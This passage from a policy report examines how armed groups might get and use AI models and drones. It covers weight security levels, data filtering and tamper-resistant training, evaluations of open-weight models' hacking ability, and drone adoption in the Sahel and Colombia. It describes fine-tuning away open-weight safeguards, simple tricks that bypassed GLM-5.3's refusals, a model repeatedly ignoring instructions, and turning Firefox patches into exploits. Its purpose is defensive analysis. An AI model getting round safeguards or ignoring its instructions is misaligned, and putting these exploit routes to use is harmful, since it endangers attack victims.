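| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
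| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

SL3 matters most for keeping weights from non-state actors because it is the level that should stop terrorist groups. The higher levels also matter if a state that steals weights might give them to a militia, as governments have done with missiles.

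The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the large size of the weights file. Suppose the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold the weights. That is enough for well over 100,000 words of answers a second, but a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others said it would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

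They also disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but running a data centre that meets such a standard is much harder than writing one.

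### Where developers say they stand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that it had added measures to protect model weights against non-state attackers. It described this as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed a stricter standard. It expected its first attempt to have flaws.

xAI has also said that its security is good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post that compares companies' safety claims, calls this "very implausible" and points out that xAI gave no justification. The post also argues that the risk of a biological attack would rise only somewhat if extremists had today's models, and that theft will matter much more for later models.

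The 2026 analysis *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, their security should be about enough to stop a terrorist group acting alone. But this is one outside estimate alongside the companies' own statements, and the Stinger audits showed how much an owner's records can differ from what inspectors find.

The companies' plans suggest that they don't consider SL3 sufficient. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six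 weeks in November 2026, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is better evidence than a policy document, because a company in a close race risks falling behind by waiting. It implies that Anthropic thought its existing security would not be good enough for the next model.

### The LLaMA leak and two later cases

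About a week after Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, someone leaked the model's weights online. Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. There is no public evidence that anyone broke into Meta's servers, so better server security would probably not have prevented the leak.

RAND says that LLaMA, one of the most capable models of its time, leaked irreversibly, and that there has arguably been one other such leak. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

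According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched the model for a limited set of users. The group reportedly used the model, which is much less serious than having its weights, because Anthropic could cut off the access.

All three cases seem to have involved someone outside the company who had legitimate access or was close to someone who did, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The same thing happened with missiles in Qatar and Iran. RAND's levels cover partners and suppliers, and SL3 requires a developer's suppliers to match its own security. A company that meets SL3 in its own data centre may therefore still fall short overall if it shares weights with a less careful customer.

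### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Once weights are public, protection has to be part of the model itself. Outsiders have removed the safeguards from open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, discusses this problem.

Ordinary safeguards are fragile because developers usually add them late. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it about dangerous subjects. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge remains. Jain and colleagues studied this kind of late training in 2023 and called the change a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If the developer removes the dangerous text before training starts, there should be no hidden knowledge to recover.

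In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small compared with leading models. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens, short pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for words from a list of biology terms associated with weapons research. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The researchers then used a small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every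 document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

The effect was measured with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse, but showed no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

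The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on text about the missing subjects. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens of text, the length of more than 2,000 books. Protections added after training had failed with at most a tenth as much retraining.

This is a strong result, but an attacker's effort is still small compared with the developer's. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. The attacker also has to find the right texts, which is probably harder than paying for the computation. This would stop most lone attackers, but it might not stop a group with a trained biologist, which is also the kind of group most able to use the answers.

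The researchers also found that a filtered model could use the missing information when they included it in a question, a weakness that more filtering cannot fix. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it never learned, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models, which might work out some of the missing facts from related science. The test models answered multiple-choice questions and were not trained to hold a conversation or carry out a long task. The strict filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, and tests in unrelated subjects would not show whether the model had become less useful to a medical researcher.

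### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released a much larger test of the same idea, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier open-weight model K3 with much more training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and to security exercises the model practised on. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general programming material.

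Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for K3 and for an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

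| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, as the last column shows, but they would also fit a test of 42 or 63. If there were only 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance.

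Even at face value, the drop is modest. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score 57 points above K3's, and the removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points. The share of failed tasks did double, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which might matter to an attacker who needs several steps to succeed in a row.

Several things could explain this. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had presumably already learned from security material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning. Hacking is also harder to separate from programming than weapons biology is from the rest of science. Someone who can read unfamiliar code and work out why it crashes already has much of the skill needed to attack it. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering does little when the necessary information comes with the question. Moonshot's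 comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

The removal may have kept Moonshot from setting a new hacking record among open models, but it did not make the released model weak at hacking. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By Moonshot's own scores, the released model was just behind DeepSeek's, while the version without the removal would have been ahead.

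Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports this. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks built for testing attacks. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US government forced Anthropic to restrict in June. Less than six months later, anyone with enough hardware could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it on these tests even though Kimi's developer had deliberately cut the model's hacking ability.

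Moonshot may also have had other reasons for the removal. Baptista notes that a week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. A developer that expects such a rule has an incentive to show that it is careful.

### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also leave the dangerous knowledge in the model but try to make it hard to reach, even by retraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with two such methods.

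One method is called circuit breaking. The developer collects harmful and harmless texts and records the model's internal signals as it processes each kind. The developer then trains the model to keep the signals for harmless texts the same while scrambling those for harmful ones. If this works, the model can no longer process a dangerous subject coherently, whether or not it would have refused to discuss it.

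The other method adds latent adversarial training. A program disturbs the model's internal signals to provoke harmful answers, and the developer trains the model to behave well anyway. This is supposed to find hidden ways to reach the dangerous knowledge before an attacker does.

A third method, TAR, simulates the attack during training. The developer repeatedly retrains the model as an attacker would and adjusts the weights so that this retraining achieves less. Its inventors tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. Other researchers had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

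According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone these protections within several hundred steps of retraining, and often sooner. The developer has to prepare for every kind of retraining in advance, because an attacker can choose a method after learning how the model was protected.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering gave some protection when the dangerous information came with the question, a case where filtering alone fails. But no combination tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. A skilled attacker would try both, so the combination mainly hinders less capable ones.

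### Tying weights to approved chips

A developer could also distribute the weights in encrypted form, so they work only on approved hardware. The main technology for this is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor.

In a typical design, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The customer's chip uses a secret it holds to sign a statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The developer's server checks the statement and sends the key only if the developer allows both. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its protected area, where even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. The developer can also end the customer's use of the model by refusing to renew the key.

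RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for weight security, and RAND included it in SL4. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. RAND also recommended developing devices that hold the weights and allow only certain operations on them.

The weak point is that the customer has the machine and can work in private on breaking into its protected hardware, which is one of the attacks RAND lists. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the secrets that Intel server processors use to sign such statements. The attack required physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with a stolen secret could make an unapproved machine look approved and receive the key to the weights.

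This kind of protection also does not suit open-weight models, because a model that needs the developer's permission to run is no longer open. It makes more sense for a developer sharing a closed model with a partner. Encrypted weights might have prevented the Mistral leak, since the customer's employee could have passed on only an unreadable file. They would have been less suitable for LLaMA, because Meta shared that model for researchers to examine and modify.

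### How these protections compare with a launch lock

Binding model weights to hardware is the closest match to a missile lock. Both leave the weapon or model fully capable but stop it from working without permission, which can be granted for a limited time. But anyone who extracts the decrypted weights from one chip can run them anywhere, so the hardware protection has to withstand every attack on every machine.

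Tamper-resistant training is also a kind of lock, although it needs no outside permission. So far it has been weak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions and assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards built into open weights, but that the safeguards may still deter opportunistic users. The experiments fit that assumption well.

Data filtering is different because the model never learns the dangerous material, so the user has nothing to unlock. It resembles selling a country vehicle-mounted launchers instead of portable ones, so that looters find missiles without the gripstocks they need. Armed groups can sometimes make a missing part, as they did with batteries for old Strelas, and an attacker can teach a model what was filtered out. But both take materials and skill, so filtering looks like the most promising protection for weights that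 a developer intends to publish. It probably works better for biology than for hacking.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for others to attack, but those models are too weak for a real attacker to want. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much more attractive target, but its weights have been public only since early November, and Moonshot's comparison did not measure how much of the lost ability retraining restores. For now, keeping the weights on the developer's own servers has the best record in practice. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft from those servers by the end of 2025.

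## Evaluations of open-weight models and the hardware they need

Anyone who downloads a published model can use all of its capabilities if they have the hardware to run it. Most public evidence about what they gain concerns hacking, because evaluators can safely let a model attack a simulated network and see at once whether it succeeded. Hacking scores are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a bomb or grow a virus.

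### Two hacking tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches: getting to the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing the program's memory, controlling the order in which instructions run, and finally running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker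 take over the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June and scored 24 percent. But K3 did not complete the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models completed it on an average of 20. Its score came entirely from partial progress, such as causing a crash or gaining access to memory. A skilled person could build on these results, but they don't give control of a computer by themselves.

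The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once, while the strongest closed models finished six and seven times out of ten.

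K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a small, badly defended network, but not on a well-maintained browser. The first result matters more for most non-state actors, because many small organisations have badly defended networks.

### Caveats in both directions

The simulated network was easier than a real one. The model started with access to it, a route to the end was guaranteed to exist, and nobody was defending it. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A company that monitored its network would have had a chance to stop K3 long before step 32.

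The sample of ten attempts is also small, so one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The scores also overstate the closed models' advantage over K3 for an attacker. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers face refusals and monitoring. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

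*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports much the same pattern from tests that the security firm Irregular ran on its own copy of K3. The model did well on self-contained problems and was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. But it had no confirmed success when it had to find flaws in real targets. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in basic knowledge of hacking.

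### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox exploits

The July results were out of date within weeks. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Simple tricks got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the team's simulated tests. The team works for Anthropic, which sells competing models and has an interest in making an open rival look careless. But Irregular, which is not a competitor, also found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's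 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This might make it awkward for attackers to use too.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the most concrete evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix some time before the fix reaches users. GLM-5.3 read these fixes, worked out what flaws they repaired and built web pages to exploit those flaws. Anyone who opened such a page in Firefox would have sent the attacker a file from their computer without clicking on anything. The model did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours and used about $1,000 of computing for each version.

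No company hosting the model refused the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the environment. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, so an attacker starting today would have to find another.

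A criminal gang with money and a few technicians would clearly gain from a model like this. A lone attacker would gain less, because someone still has to set up the work, lure victims to the page and use what comes back. But once one person publishes a working set-up, the next attacker needs only the $1,000.

Public results on biology are more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. This measures how often the model answers, not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

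### How many months open models trail

An open model's capability can also be described by how long ago the best closed models were equally good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first public closed model to match an open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

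A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag later grew to 93 days. Raschka also gives the lag at release for some earlier models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no steady trend.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by more in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where the gap was wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,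 estimated the gap in general ability at 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026 in its running list, *Open-weight models*.

The estimated gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, the shorter estimates understate the gap.

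| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
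| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates of the delay vary widely, from three to ten months, but all are under a year. They all start from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have had the model for some time before that.

The number of months also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. When AISI later found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5, it judged that the gap had broadly held. But the models people could download had become much more capable. Still, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network.

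### Testing for the worst case before release

The government tested K3 as its developer supplied it. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model for a particular purpose, so a developer deciding whether to publish them needs to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, describes the tests. The researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss for harmful uses, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve practice challenges that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

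Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "high" risk level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests as shipped. Its main weakness is that the simulated attackers had a deadline, while real attackers can keep trying for years, with training methods and tools that did not exist when the developer ran the test. OpenAI was also judging its own product.

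Comparing a release with the open models people can already download is sensible, but if each developer may go slightly beyond the last, the abilities available to everyone can rise a long way without any single release looking like a large step. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed risk level guards against this, as long as the company doesn't change that level.

The tests of Chinese open models in 2026 were less demanding. AISI and CAISI published their report about a week after K3's announcement and ran only some of their tests. In its July study of the gap, AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried special methods to get the most out of them. A worst-case test of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have shown whether retraining restores the hacking skill that Moonshot had tried to leave out.

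### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each one takes 4 bits, the weights need 11.2 trillion bits of memory, or 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 80 gives 17.5, so the weights alone need at least 18 accelerators.

In practice, 18 accelerators would not be enough, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Accelerators usually come in machines of eight, so three machines would provide 24 accelerators and 1,920 gigabytes, which leaves about 500 gigabytes for that text. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably so that the model can serve many people quickly.

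The calculations are less of an obstacle. K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Irregular, it uses 104 billion, or about 4 percent. The machine has to hold all the parameters but reads only 52 gigabytes of them per token.

A patient user can therefore run the model without accelerators by keeping the weights in a large server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. If the memory can deliver 400 gigabytes a second, the server can write at most about eight tokens, or six words, a second. This would be tolerable for asking questions but far too slow for an attack that runs to tens of millions of tokens.

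### Renting, compression and smaller models

Few attackers would need to buy this hardware, because they could rent it. If a cloud company charges $3 an hour for each accelerator, renting 24 would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. The $160,000 that a Stinger can cost on the black market would pay for about three months of rental.

Using a hosted copy is cheaper still, because many customers share the machines. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $200 and $1,000 before discounts. AISI estimated that a run of that length on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested.

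Someone who uses a hosted model loses the main advantage of having the weights, because the host can keep logs and cut off a customer. But any company may host a published model, so a customer turned away by one host can go to another. The Firefox experiment suggests that hosts were not monitoring use closely.

Compressing K3 from 4 bits per parameter to 2 would reduce the memory it needs to 700 gigabytes, or nine accelerators. Rounding the parameters this coarsely makes a model less accurate, and small errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98 percent of the time would complete about half its attempts, while one that is right 95 percent of the time would complete about a fifth.

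Using a smaller model reduces the need for hardware the most. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, a quarter as many as K3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It fits on one machine with eight accelerators, but it was the top open model for hacking in October, ahead of K3.

| Model | Parameters | Bits for each | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators |
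|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2 | 700 GB | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 4 | 350 GB | 5 |
| Larger gpt-oss model | 117 billion | 4 | 59 GB | 1 |

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that lag still holds and also applies to hacking, someone could run a model as good at hacking as K3 on a home computer by about the middle of 2027. Both conditions are uncertain because the finding is more than a year old and concerned general ability.

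### Whether hardware works like a gripstock

A missile cannot be fired without a gripstock, but someone with too little hardware for an AI model can still run it slowly, compress it, or use a smaller one that does most of the same things. They can also rent accelerators the same day, whereas an armed group may wait years for a supplier of gripstocks.

Missile batteries are a closer comparison because armed groups found ways to replace them. This took some technical skill, as compressing a model does. But each group had to make its own batteries, whereas hobbyists usually publish a compressed model within days, and anyone can then download it.

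The need for user training may be the closest parallel between missiles and models. The $100,000 spent on the Firefox project, which included early experiments and testing, seems to reflect an obstacle like the one untrained Darfur rebels faced with their Iglas. But practicing with a model uses only time and computing, not missiles. Each new version of a model can also do more of the work. K3 once completed a 20-hour attack by itself, which neither earlier open model in AISI's July study is reported to have done.

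Commey distinguishes having a model's weights from being able to use them, which also requires enough computing power. A state-backed militia may get both from its patron. Insurgents in the field are unlikely to have their own servers, but a sympathiser abroad can rent some for them. A lone attacker can afford to use a hosted model or run a small one, but probably not to run a private copy of the largest.

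Hardware requirements therefore limit private use more than use in general. How much protection this gives depends on whether cloud companies and model hosts check what their customers are doing, and on how long the most dangerous abilities need more memory than an attacker can keep at home.

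## Case reports of armed groups using drone software and AI

Tests show what a model could do for an armed group, but only reports from wars and criminal cases show what such groups actually use. These reports are fairly good for drones, because attacks leave wreckage and attackers often film them, but much weaker for AI models.

### How armed groups took up drones

In 2011 a Canadian veteran travelled from Malta on a tuna boat with a small surveillance drone in his luggage and delivered it to Libyan rebels. Donors in eight countries had paid for it, according to European Security & Defence (2025), and the rebels used it to scout on their march to Tripoli.

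The Islamic State armed ordinary hobby drones and was using them against Iraqi and American forces by 2017, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

Business Standard's *Non-state groups get new arms from states* (2026) reports that all the attack drones the Houthis in Yemen acquired in the past ten years came from Iran, based on the records of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms transfers. In Sudan, both the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) fly armed drones, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*. The RSF reportedly got its larger drones and some of its missiles from foreign backers.

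In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, armed groups mostly started with commercial drones. The first documented attack came in September 2023, when JNIM, the local affiliate of al-Qaeda, dropped two home-made bombs on a rival militia in Mali. Neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED published in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The separatist Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) and two branches of the Islamic State, one around Lake Chad (ISWAP) and one in the Sahel, now have armed drones too. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, counted 245 incidents involving the four groups.

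Criminal groups and insurgents in Latin America have adopted drones just as quickly. The Guardian (2026) reports that almost all of Colombia's major armed groups were believed to be using armed drones by 2025. Drone attacks in Mexico had already risen steeply by 2022, and Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) describes a cartel unit there dedicated to operating drones.

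| Groups | Who counted | Period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | ACLED | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 |
| JNIM and the FLA together | ACLED | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 |
| ISWAP | ACLED | Since 2024 | 15 |
| All four Sahel and Lake Chad groups | Lyammouri and Milnes | September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
| Colombian groups | ACLED | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 1, 38, 149 |
| Colombian groups | Defence ministry | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 0, 61, 333 |

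The totals depend on what counts as an attack. ACLED normally records several strikes on one place in one day as a single event, and it counts strikes during a ground battle as part of that battle, as its *The war from the sky* (2025) explains. This may partly explain why Colombia's defence ministry counted more than twice as many attacks in 2025 as ACLED did. But both Colombian counts start near zero, and better reporting is unlikely to explain so much growth in two years.

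### What drone software does

An autopilot reads a drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep it steady. With a satellite receiver, it can also hold a position, follow a list of points on a map or fly home by itself. Hobbyists began publishing free autopilots around 2010, and the best known, ArduPilot and PX4, now fly survey aircraft and farm drones worldwide. ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon, but its licence lets anyone use and change the code for any purpose. Ukraine reportedly used ArduPilot in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases.

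Visual navigation uses a camera instead of satellite signals to work out where the drone is. The software tracks how the ground moves beneath the drone or compares the view with stored images. Terminal guidance covers the last part of the flight. A person picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link fails.

With all of these, a person still chooses the target. To choose its own target, a drone also needs a trained model that recognises a type of object, and someone has to let it attack without further approval. Many news reports call all of these capabilities "autonomous", which makes the recorded cases look more advanced than they are.

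### Remote control and claims of autonomy

No published account of the Sahel attacks confirms that a drone chose its own target. In March 2026 the FLA used 18 pilots to fly about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. Observers called the attack a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes use "swarm" for any large coordinated launch, but note that this attack does not meet the stricter definitions of NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight.

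Some of the footage is harder to interpret. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a moving target again, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a drone that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle. Either phrase could mean that tracking software was steering the drone, or only that the pilot was skilled. Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as evidence of the operators' skill. An FLA spokesman would not tell Reuters which drones the group uses. An investigator could learn more from the electronics of a captured drone than from the video.

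The FLA has also reportedly used drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. A pilot controls the drone for the whole flight, so this way of avoiding jamming does not require AI.

The Houthis' long-range Iranian drones are more automated in that they fly a route someone entered before launch. This works against fixed targets such as oil plants and doesn't require the drone to recognise anything.

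The best-known claim about drones hunting people by themselves comes from Libya. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and similar weapons had pursued retreating fighters in 2020, and that these weapons could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not show that any of them had attacked that way. The forces using them belonged to the internationally recognised government, not to a rebel group.

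Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI and better robotics to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence from a distance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that terrorists can use ready-made image-analysis software to identify targets. Both are probably right about what is possible, since Russia and Ukraine already use terminal guidance on a large scale, but neither documents an armed group doing either.

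### Which part was hardest to obtain

Each drone costs a few hundred dollars. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the Sahel groups bought commercial models, which were smuggled into the desert and refitted. These groups already had experience with explosives from years of making roadside bombs.

Basic flight software comes with the drone. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, a paper from the Danish research institute DIIS, lists autonomous flight features among the reasons small groups can use drones with little infrastructure. Free autopilots had been available for more than ten years when JNIM made its first drone attack, so a lack of flight software can't have been what held these groups back.

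Acquiring skill took much longer. The FLA's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had given its members a 30-day training course outside Mali in 2023, and that the group first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that the country supports illegal armed groups in the region, and Reuters could not establish who the trainers were.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of training (nearly 480 for each of the 18 pilots) and about 180 practice drones. They think preparation may have begun in July 2024, 20 months before the attack. These figures are rough because they come from Ukrainian training data, adjusted for conditions such as heat, dust and access to flight simulators, rather than from the FLA's own records, which nobody outside the group has seen.

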